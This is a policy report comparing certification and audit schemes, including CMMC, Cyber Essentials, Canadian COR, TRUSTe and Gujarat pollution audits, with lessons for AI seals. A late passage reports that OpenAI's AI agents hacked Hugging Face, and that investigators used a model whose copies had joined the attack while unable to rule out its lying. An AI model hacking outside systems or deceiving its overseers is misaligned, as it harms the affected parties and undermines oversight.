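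No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare attacks on the same firms before and after certification. The government may already have some of the necessary data. Its Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey covers medium-sized and large organisations, and 82 percent of businesses in it reported an incident in the past year. Adoption of Cyber Essentials among larger companies has risen from 23 to 30 percent, so a researcher could compare companies that adopted it with similar ones that didn't.

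### How defence contractors vouched for themselves

American defence contractors have to meet a much longer standard, NIST SP 800-171, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version used in defence contracts has 110 security requirements. It protects sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of a weapon part. Contractors that handle this information had to meet the standard by the end of 2017. They vouched for their own compliance by signing a contract that included the requirement, and the Pentagon rarely checked.

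In July 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General reported that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls, including basic ones such as strong passwords, multifactor authentication and fixes for known flaws. Auditors also found that contracting offices had no process for checking a company's systems before awarding it a contract. In 2023 the Inspector General reviewed several years of audits and found that the same kinds of weakness kept recurring.

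From late 2020, contractors had to give the Pentagon a cybersecurity score. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. The score made contractors' statements about their security more precise, but in most cases they still scored themselves.

The scores could be badly wrong. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, according to the Justice Department.

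### Penalties for a false score

The government brought the MORSECORP case under the False Claims Act, which also backs the federal rules on biased AI. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor can't avoid liability by choosing not to check.

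A whistleblower can start such a case and keep part of the money. In the MORSECORP case the whistleblower's share was $851,000. This is a good way to uncover what Cihon and colleagues call Potemkin attributes, which only insiders can see. An engineer who knows that the company never turned on multifactor authentication has the evidence and a strong financial reason to report it.

How well the threat deters contractors still depends on the chance of being caught. A contractor that saves $500,000 by skipping some of the 110 requirements expects to come out ahead unless it thinks its chance of having to pay $4.6 million is above about 11 percent. But a numerical score is easier to prove false than a broad promise like those in California's planned attestations for AI vendors.

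### CMMC and outside assessment

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to stop relying on contractors' own assurances about their cybersecurity. The first version, in 2020, had five levels, which the Pentagon later reduced to three.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
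| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor or an outside assessor, every three years, depending on the contract |
| 3 | Sensitive information of particular interest to foreign states | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies, which exposes it to liability under the False Claims Act between assessments. A company that scores at least 88 of the 110 points can get a conditional Level 2 certificate if its gaps are minor, but it must close them within 180 days.

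The Pentagon planned to introduce the requirements in four phases:

1. From 10 November 2025, self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2
2. From 10 November 2026, outside assessments at Level 2
3. From 10 November 2027, government assessments at Level 3
4. From 10 November 2028, the full programme in all contracts it covers

Outside assessment was central to the plan. When the Pentagon issued the programme's main rule in 2024, it expected that at Level 2 more than 76,000 companies would need an outside assessment and only about 4,000 would assess themselves.

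In the same rule, the Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend more than $37,000 over three years on a Level 2 self-assessment, or nearly $105,000 with an outside assessor. Both estimates exclude the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors already had to meet them. That is fair accounting, but many companies had not met them. The assessment alone could be too expensive for a small supplier. A machine shop that makes $30,000 a year in profit on defence work would make $90,000 over the three years, less than the cost of the outside assessment.

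### The suspension of July 2026

In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program, CMMC, four months before outside assessments were due to become compulsory. The decision followed concerns about the burden on small contractors, according to Singsit (2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). The Pentagon kept the self-assessments and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Contractors must still protect sensitive information (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*).

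By late October, the task force in charge of the review had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force in December, when a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon. The firm argues that the Pentagon should have gone through public rulemaking before pausing the outside checks (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

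The Pentagon is therefore relying mainly on contractors' own word again, seven years after its Inspector General found that this didn't work. The problem has probably not gone away. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys from August 2026, which found that contractors had become more confident about their compliance while their ability to prove it lagged behind. Both surveys came from companies that sell compliance products or services and therefore have an interest in finding a gap.

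Some contractors are still pursuing certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by the assessment company Redspin, in which most respondents either had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. They may expect the requirement to return, or their larger customers may want the certificate. Contractors who answer an assessor's survey are also likely to be more committed to certification than average.

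The suspension hurts the companies that prepared early, because they paid for a certificate that their rivals don't yet need. It could also make suppliers more reluctant to invest in the next scheme, because they may doubt that the government will keep to its deadline. In the invented six-tender example used earlier, an unsafe firm gained 450,000 euros from the seal and spent 410,000 euros on improvements and the fee. If the firm saw a 10 percent chance that the government would drop the requirement before the first tender, its expected gain would fall to 405,000 euros, less than it would spend.

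### A short list or a long standard

Cyber Essentials is far cheaper. Since November 2026 the British government has paid 75 percent of the price of the basic certificate for small and medium-sized firms, so they pay £80 to £125 plus tax, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). This implies a full price of £320 to £500 before tax. At that price a government can require the certificate without driving away many small suppliers, though some will have to spend more to meet the controls.

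The price is low partly because the assessor does little at the basic level. The Plus level, where someone tests the company's systems, is a fairer comparison with an outside CMMC assessment, but only a third of certificate holders have it.

The two schemes also defend against different attackers. The British scheme isn't designed to stop the advanced, targeted attacks that a company with drawings of a missile part has to worry about. Adopting the five British controls therefore wouldn't solve the Pentagon's problem, but the Pentagon could concentrate outside assessment on the requirements that matter most. Its scoring system already ranks the requirements, and the Inspector General found failures in some of the most basic ones.

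A short list of requirements is easier to verify. An assessor can check a sample of laptops to see whether the latest fixes are installed. Many of the 110 American requirements are just as concrete, but others concern plans, training and regular reviews, which are easier to comply with only on paper. Every extra requirement also takes time to assess, and a rushed assessor will tend to rely on documents.

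The American scheme has stronger penalties, but they were already in force when contractors were reporting false scores. There is better evidence that the British scheme's controls work, but little evidence that certified firms apply them. Neither government has shown that its certificate reduces successful attacks.

A short list would be harder to write for AI. Such and colleagues took flaws from a public database and checked each one against five well-understood controls, but AI developers and buyers agree much less about which few safeguards would prevent most failures. For a benefits chatbot, a first list might require the vendor to fix the model version, test every update in each language, keep the chatbot out of case files it doesn't need, log its answers, and name someone who can switch it off. An assessor could check all five in a day or two. Before making the list compulsory, a government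 could test it against a sample of known chatbot failures, much as Such and colleagues tested the five controls.

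## The safety certificate required of Canadian construction firms

Construction firms in Canada often need a Certificate of Recognition (COR) to win public contracts. It shows that a firm has passed an audit of how it manages workplace safety. The scheme is voluntary, began in Alberta in the mid-1990s and has spread to most provinces. Provincial insurers record injuries at certified and uncertified firms, so researchers have been able to compare firms' injury records before and after certification. Nobody appears to have made a similar before-and-after comparison for Cyber Essentials or CMMC.

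### The audit and the rebate

Christopher McLeod of the University of British Columbia has led most of this research. British Columbia's audit has eight elements, each worth 10 to 15 percent of the score, according to his *The effectiveness of COR in preventing work injury* (2019). The auditor reads documents and interviews people at the firm for all eight elements, and also observes the workplace for four of them, including hazard control and accident investigation. A firm with a well-written procedure that its workers have never heard of should therefore lose marks in the interviews. The pass mark is 80 percent, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019).

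McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018) describe Alberta's version in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, an evaluation funded by the provincial government. A certificate lasts three years. An outside auditor does the first audit and the renewal audit, and the firm audits itself in each of the two years between. A firm with ten or fewer employees can instead earn a small-employer certificate by assessing itself and having a safety association review the result.

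Certified firms can also save on premiums for the provincial insurance that compensates injured workers. In Alberta, they get back up to 20 percent if their claims cost less than a target, and these refunds were forecast to exceed C$72 million for 2016. British Columbia's rebate is 10 percent of the basic premium, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (2016). Many firms therefore had a reason to apply even if they never bid for public work.

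### Public buyers that require it

Manitoba Infrastructure and Transportation (2011) was already asking for COR or an equivalent in July 2011. Several large buyers in Ontario followed, according to *Certificate of Recognition (COR™) Pre-Qualification Bid Requirements* (2016), a list from IHSA, the association that runs the scheme there. The City of Vaughan (2023) dates its rule to March 2020.

| Buyer | First requirement | Planned extension |
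|---|---|---|
| Manitoba Infrastructure and Transportation | By July 2011, contracts of C$100,000 or more | – |
| Toronto Transit Commission | July 2014, contracts over C$25 million | All contracts from January 2018 |
| Infrastructure Ontario | September 2016, main firms bidding for large privately financed projects | Projects it manages directly, from spring 2018 |
| Metrolinx, a regional transport agency | October 2016, contracts of C$10 million or more | All contracts from January 2018 |
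| City of Toronto | January 2017, contracts over C$25 million | All contracts from January 2019 |
| City of Vaughan | March 2020, with dates that depend on contract value | – |

The Toronto Transit Commission phased in its rule so that there would be enough certified contractors for competitive bidding. Metrolinx at first let firms bid for smaller contracts if they had registered for the scheme but were not yet certified. Both steps gave firms more time to meet the requirement.

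The City of Toronto now requires a safety certificate for every construction contract, whatever its value, but since 31 March 2025 it has also accepted ISO 45001 and an Ontario government scheme. Subcontractors don't need a certificate, though they must follow the main contractor's safety programme. Alberta's transport department requires COR for highway, bridge and water projects and does not accept the small-employer version, according to the Government of Alberta's *Transportation construction*.

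### Before and after certification

The first study in British Columbia compared 5,106 certified firms with about 205,000 others. After allowing for earlier differences between the groups, McLeod found that certified firms had 12 to 17 percent fewer serious injuries. He warned that the design couldn't show whether certification caused the difference.

In later studies, the researchers matched each certified firm with uncertified firms of similar size and insurance rates in the same part of the industry, then compared how injuries changed in both groups. In British Columbia, they matched 5,224 certified firms with 4,334 others. ConstructConnect, a construction news service, reported that injuries causing disability or death fell 12 percent more at certified firms between 2003 and 2016, and serious injuries fell 11 percent more.

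Alberta's data cover 14,377 certified firms and 11,338 matches from 2000 to 2015, counting a firm twice if it works in two industries. McLeod and colleagues estimated separately how certified firms differed from their matches before certification and how much the difference grew afterwards. The table gives their results for lost-time injuries, which keep a worker off work beyond the day of the accident. A ratio of 0.91 means 9 percent fewer injuries. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

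| Alberta firms | Injury rate before certification, relative to matched firms | Further change after certification |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) | 0.86 (0.83–0.88) |
| Construction | 0.91 (0.85–0.98) | 0.91 (0.87–0.96) |
| Construction, full certificate | 0.95 (0.88–1.03) | 0.90 (0.85–0.95) |
| Construction, small-employer certificate | 0.81 (0.72–0.91) | 1.01 (0.90–1.14) |

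For every 100 lost-time injuries a year at uncertified construction firms, similar firms that later got certified would have had 91 before certification and about 83 afterwards. Roughly half of the final gap of 17 existed before certification, so a buyer who credited the whole gap to the certificate would overstate its benefit by a factor of two.

The result in the last row looks like a pure selection effect. Small builders that got the certificate were already 19 percent safer than their matches beforehand, and the gap did not widen afterward. For firms with the full certificate, most of the difference appeared after certification. The type of audit may matter more than the size of the firm. In Saskatchewan, firms with fewer than 20 workers improved if they held the full certificate, according to the Partnership for Work, Health and Safety's *Certificate of Recognition (COR) audit program*,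 though researchers found no effect in small firms in Ontario.

Results also vary by industry. In Alberta, lost-time injuries fell by a further 25 percent in manufacturing (confidence interval 20 to 30 percent) and 20 percent in transport, but there was no clear change in oil and gas. In British Columbia, the largest effects were in manufacturing and forestry, and there was no effect in transport. McLeod and colleagues suggest that certification works well in factories because conditions stay much the same, so the audit reflects what happens during the rest of the year. An AI product is more like a building site, which changes from week to week.

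Certification did not necessarily cause the fall that followed it, either. As in the OHSAS 18001 study, a firm may have got certified as part of a wider effort on safety. McLeod and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, and they had no data on earlier inspections or penalties, which might have helped identify such firms.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

Certified firms could also record fewer injuries because they report them differently. Alberta's rebate depends on the cost of claims, so firms have a reason to discourage claims or to bring injured workers back on light duties.

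Some of Alberta's improvement looks like a change in how firms handled injuries. "Disabling injuries", which include those that lead only to modified duties, fell by 3 percent after certification (confidence interval 0 to 6 percent), compared with 14 percent for lost-time injuries. For a group of firms with 100 disabling injuries a year, half of them involving lost time, this would mean 7 fewer lost-time injuries but only 3 fewer disabling injuries overall. The other 4 would have become cases of modified duties, either because the injuries were milder or because firms managed them differently. In construction, disabling injuries didn't fall over the whole period (1.02, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.07).

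The evidence from the later years, 2011 to 2015, is more convincing. In that period, certification in Alberta's construction industry was associated with 19 percent fewer lost-time injuries and 9 percent fewer disabling injuries (interval 3 to 15 percent). Moving injured workers to light duties would not reduce the count of disabling injuries.

Serious injuries offer a way to test for under-reporting, because a firm can hide a bruised hand much more easily than a crushed one. If certification mainly taught firms to hide injuries, minor claims should fall most. The opposite happened in British Columbia, where claims for medical care alone did not fall. Macpherson and McLeod (2026) found the same pattern in Ontario, in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system*, which matched 346 certified firms with 310 others:

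| Ontario injuries | Change after certification, relative to matched firms |
|---|---|
| Lost-time | 0.72 (0.63–0.84) |
| High-impact | 0.80 (0.66–0.97) |
| No lost time | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) |

These figures also suggest that relabelling injuries does not explain the whole 28 percent fall in lost-time claims. If Ontario firms had two claims without lost time for every one with it, relabelling on that scale would have raised claims without lost time by 14 percent, which is well outside the confidence interval. Relabelling could still explain part of the fall, or a real drop in minor injuries could have hidden the rise it caused.

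The audit marks firms on reporting, so certified firms might record minor injuries more carefully, and the test could then miss a real improvement. Earlier research in British Columbia also found that the insurer's data omitted some work-related deaths and serious injuries that appeared in coroners' and hospital records. But McLeod and colleagues point out that under-reporting exaggerates the benefit of certification only if firms under-report more while certified than they did before. Unreported minor injuries probably don't explain the results in British Columbia and Ontario, although Macpherson and McLeod warn that unmeasured selection may account for some of the effect in construction.

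### Firms that joined to win contracts

A government planning an AI seal would want to know whether firms that get certified because a buyer requires it improve as much as firms that volunteered earlier. No published study of COR appears to have separated firms by their reason for joining.

The nearest evidence on whether firms that certify to win contracts comply only on paper comes from Ontario, where major buyers began to require the certificate soon after it was introduced in 2012. The estimated fall in lost-time injuries was larger there than in the western provinces, and was greatest among large and recently certified firms. According to a second ConstructConnect article, the researchers suggested that bidding requirements might explain why Ontario's certified firms were so large. If firms that joined for contracts had complied only on paper, one would expect a smaller effect in Ontario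 than in the west.

But Ontario's construction firms also had fewer injuries to begin with, so preventing the same number there produces a bigger percentage fall. McLeod also told ConstructConnect that the figure might change as the programme matured and the early-adopter effect faded. The certificate's effect grew over time in Alberta as well, so recent certificates may be better than older ones.

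Toronto's phased rule would allow a fairer test. Firms that mostly bid for contracts above C$25 million needed a certificate in January 2017, while those bidding for C$10 million to C$25 million had another year. A researcher could link bidding records to injury claims and see whether injuries fell first among firms bidding for the larger contracts. The city chose the dates, so safety-minded firms couldn't cause the difference by volunteering early. However, many firms above and below the threshold would already have been certified for other buyers.

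### What audit scores predict

Among Alberta firms with the full certificate, those scoring 80 to 84 percent on the audit had 43 percent more lost-time injuries than those scoring 100 (confidence interval 6 to 93 percent). A buyer who asked only whether a firm was certified would have missed this difference. Asking bidders for the audit report is a sensible way to find it, and Toronto reserves the right to do so.

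Scores on the small-employer audit had no clear relationship with injuries, and nearly half of these firms scored 100. In British Columbia's construction audits, scores predicted injuries about equally well for large and small firms, so the result probably isn't due to small firms having few injuries to analyse. The relationship between scores and injuries in British Columbia was consistent when an outsider did the audit and much weaker when the firm audited itself. Both kinds of audit used similar questions, but only the outside audits gave reliable answers, which is some of the best available evidence against relying on attestations.

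Some parts of the British Columbia audit were also much more informative than others. McLeod compared firms with low and high scores on each element:

| Audit element | Serious injuries at the lowest-scoring firms |
|---|---|
| Investigations and reporting | 53% more |
| Hazard assessment and control | 28% more |
| Company health and safety policy | 14% more |
| Safe work practices | 4% more |
| Company rules | 3% fewer |

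A firm with many accidents also has more investigations for an auditor to criticise, which may explain part of the first result. Still, how a firm dealt with hazards and accidents was a better guide than its rules. An AI auditor might similarly learn more from a supplier's last ten failures than from its policy on responsible AI.

An audit can also reward a practice that doesn't improve the outcome. British Columbia once offered certified firms an additional certificate for helping injured workers return to work. The additional certificate encouraged firms to offer modified duties, but the Partnership for Work, Health and Safety found no sign that injured workers returned any sooner than at firms with only the ordinary certificate.

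### The records that AI buyers lack

These studies were possible because injury insurers collect unusually good data. British Columbia's insurer covers about 93 percent of the province's workers, according to *Descriptive Epidemiology of Serious Work-Related Injuries in British Columbia, Canada*, and records the diagnosis, cause and outcome of each accepted claim.

| What the researchers had | What an AI buyer usually has |
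|---|---|
| An outside insurer that decides which injuries count | Faults counted and described by the supplier |
| Injured workers who need to file a claim to be paid | Users who gain little by reporting a wrong answer |
| Payroll data to estimate how many people were at risk | Usage figures that the supplier may not share |
| Injury records from before certification | Products that may be newer than the seal |
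| Thousands of firms and frequent injuries | Few suppliers and, for the worst failures, few events |

In Alberta, the researchers had to drop about one in six otherwise usable certified firms for lack of data from before certification. This would be a particular problem with AI startups, because a company that gets a seal in its first year would have no earlier records for comparison.

A similar study of AI suppliers could easily miss a worthwhile improvement if it covered too few firms. Ontario's study had 346 certified firms, about as many as applied for Dubai's AI seal in its first three months. Even with good insurance records, the study's estimate for high-impact injuries ranges from a 3 percent fall to a 34 percent fall.

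Governments may already have comparable records for some AI systems. Suppose several cities use software from different suppliers to help decide housing-benefit claims. People who are wrongly refused have a reason to appeal, a tribunal decides whether the refusal was wrong, and each city knows how many claims it handled. A researcher could measure how the number of overturned refusals per 10,000 claims changed after each supplier was certified, and compare that with the change in cities using uncertified software. The researcher could also count cases where someone lost their home separately, to check whether errors had fallen or only complaints had.

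Counting appeals would miss people who gave up without appealing. As with injuries, this would bias the comparison only if certification changed how often people gave up. For example, a certified supplier might make refusal letters clearer, so more people would learn they could appeal.

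## Who chooses and pays the certifier

In the Canadian audits, scores from outside auditors predicted injuries much better than the scores firms gave themselves. But outside auditors usually depend on the firms they audit for their income. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the audited firm hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. An auditor can lose a client by reporting a fault, and can win others by becoming known as lenient.

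### Leniency and reputation

In the earlier invented example of a single tender, a certifier collects 10,000 euros from each of 100 safe and 100 unsafe firms, or 2 million euros in all. If it becomes strict enough that the unsafe firms stop applying, it loses half that income and has to spend more on each assessment. Buyers may benefit little, because the unsafe firms can go to a more lenient certifier whose certificate counts just as much in a tender.

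The usual reply is that even a selfish certifier should want to be accurate to protect its reputation, because suppliers will stop paying for its certificates if buyers learn that they mean little. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence for this in a very lax market, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

Reputation can keep certifiers strict only if buyers find out which ones are lenient, and the faults in an AI product may be rare or hidden. Reputation matters even less when a certificate is required to bid, because suppliers then need one whether or not anyone believes it. Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, also suggests that income can outweigh reputation. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charges the companies it rates and one that charges investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies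 plausibly had more business at stake.

### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe, the best-known online privacy seal of the 2000s, charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on the sites' own accounts of their practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, used safety ratings for about half a million popular sites to test whether those with the seal deserved more trust than others.

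The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites much as a customer would. The software gave each web form a different email address and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs the sites offered, scanned them for spyware, and looked for scams and links to other bad sites.

| Sites | Number rated | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4 percent) |
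| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5 percent) |
| With the stricter BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0 percent) |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman shows that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. But about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones.

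Complicated sites have more ways to fail the tests, and their operators may also be more likely to want a seal, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The gap narrowed to very roughly 7 percent against 5 percent.

Weak checks can lead to what economists call adverse selection. Good and bad sites can get the seal at about the same cost, so the sites that gain most from it are the most eager to apply. A site that few people would otherwise trust with their email address may gain a lot from a seal, while a famous retailer gets customers without one.

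Edelman thinks the good reputation of TRUSTe's early members later attracted worse sites to the seal. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4 percent for more popular members because it covers all 1,554 members. But Edelman judged earlier members by their later behaviour, so he may have missed bad sites that had closed by then.

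SiteAdvisor also measured something different from what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe had no rule against sending people hundreds of emails a week, and an address given to one certified site received 485. So the result may be largely due to TRUSTe's low standard, not just to lenient assessment. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It said 12 percent of applicants did not earn the seal, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. This doesn't contradict Edelman's numbers, since a site can improve and still be worse than average. TRUSTe was much less strict after certification. Edelman found a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years, and TRUSTe concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

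The Better Business Bureau, which ran BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail. Its members look more trustworthy, but the sample is too small to be sure. Only 3 of the 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the ordinary rate, but chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about 7 percent of the time. Among complicated sites, the published estimate suggests that BBBOnLine members are less trustworthy, though it is also imprecise.

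The history of the two seals is stronger evidence against relying on reputation. BBBOnLine charged about as much as TRUSTe but was slow to approve applicants. It issued 631 privacy seals and then closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined, while TRUSTe stayed in business.

In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to settle charges from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, while stating on its website that it reviewed members every year. TRUSTe also allegedly let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

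TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March, also requires it to keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years. These charges concerned false statements about the process, so a certifier that carried out every review and passed everyone would not have faced them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

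The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, its High Court has required certain highly polluting plants to have an annual audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator.

This system already had sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their own certification every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

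Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to it, while another 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
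3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

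Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

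Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit on airborne particles, but 59 percent of back-check readings exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest auditors taking part.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1 percent of readings are capped.

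The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties probably explain why those plants cut the most. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to lead to severe penalties.

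The experiment shows that the four reforms worked in combination, but not how much each contributed. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when this payment began. But the researchers also reassigned auditors that year, which may explain part of the jump.

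The evidence for back-checks alone is weaker. After an unexpected back-check at one plant under the old system, auditors reported more accurately at other plants under that system. The data cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the near doubling of pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depended on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and kept inventing readings. Back-checks would also have done little if plants could still choose an auditor known for leniency.

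The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant, including some of the equipment plants bought to reduce pollution, and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with auditors.

### Who pays for AI assessments

AI assessors can face similar pressure even when they don't charge a fee. In August 2026, the non-profit METR published an inquiry into how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face the month before. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI did not pay for the work but gave METR free credits to use its models. METR estimates it used about $400,000 worth.

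Albergotti (2026) called this "a bill covered by OpenAI" in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*. That is accurate, but the credits paid for computing, not for the investigators' time. METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employee donations appears to have become stricter. METR's founder, Barnes, said in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from some of these employees and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

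OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR was free to describe the terms of the inquiry and to say whether the removals mattered. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

OpenAI's control over the inquiry was probably a bigger problem than the credits. The company set the dates METR could examine. Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix the problems. The investigators initially had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, gave them more data and let them run its model ten times as fast. The extra access made the report much better, but OpenAI could have refused it.

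At the California hearing, METR's Rif Saurous described the pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies, and METR felt that pressure itself. It worried that the inquiry might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and says this affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An assessor can therefore have a reason to be lenient even when it has no fee to lose.

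The investigators also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no cases of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. An assessor with its own computing budget could check the analysis with another company's model, but only if OpenAI let the transcripts leave its systems. Donors could provide such a budget. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026, which would cover one inquiry of this size but not two.

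METR is not a certifier, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR has not meant to claim that it has audited anything. But an organisation that issued seals on these terms would face the same pressure.

### Options for a government

California's ban on fees that depend on the result still leaves developers free to choose a lenient verifier. A government could go further in several ways.

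If the state chose the assessor, assessors would not win extra business by being lenient, but the state would need staff to match them with products and check for conflicts of interest. Each new assessor would also have to learn how the company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in complex settings.

The main weakness of assigning assessors to frontier AI developers is that there are too few assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, credits the strongest independent work on frontier models to "a few small outfits" and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. With only three assessors, a developer would soon be assigned the same one again. Assignment would be easier for ordinary products such as benefits chatbots, which more firms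 could test.

A government could also appoint its own experts. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). But public assessors can have conflicts of interest too. In Dubai, the centre that awards the AI seal also promotes the industry.

**Pooled fees.** Suppliers could pay into a fund that pays every assessor at a fixed rate. The rate has to cover proper testing, so suppliers may pay more than they do now. In Gujarat, the fixed rate was nearly twice the market price. A flat levy would also be hard on small firms such as chatbot startups, which can't afford the $400,000 for computing that a frontier developer could easily pay. Pooling does little if suppliers still choose their assessors, because lenient assessors will get more work.

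The government can check assessors by repeating a random sample of their assessments. Suppose an assessor reports that a benefits chatbot gets 3.5 percent of answers wrong, but a second team asks 400 new questions and finds 36 wrong answers, or 9 percent. If the assessor's figure were right, the team would expect about 14 wrong answers and would almost never find 36 by chance. If the government repeats one in five assessments, an assessor that files five false reports a year has a 67 percent chance that at least one of them is repeated.

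Repeat testing by a second team could add up to a fifth to the cost of testing, or less if the repeat tests are shorter. The second team needs the same version of the product, which may no longer exist if the vendor rents its model from another company. Repeat testing works better for error rates than for questions about management, such as whether a safety officer could really stop a release.

Certifiers could publish how many applicants they refuse and how many certificates they withdraw. This would cost almost nothing, but the numbers are hard to interpret. TRUSTe refused 12 percent of applicants, yet the sites it certified were still worse than average. A very strict certifier might refuse nobody, because unsafe firms wouldn't bother to apply. Naming the refused firms would be more useful, since it would stop them from quietly trying another certifier. But it could deter safe firms from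 applying if they fear a mistaken refusal, so certifiers could share the names only with each other until any appeal is over.

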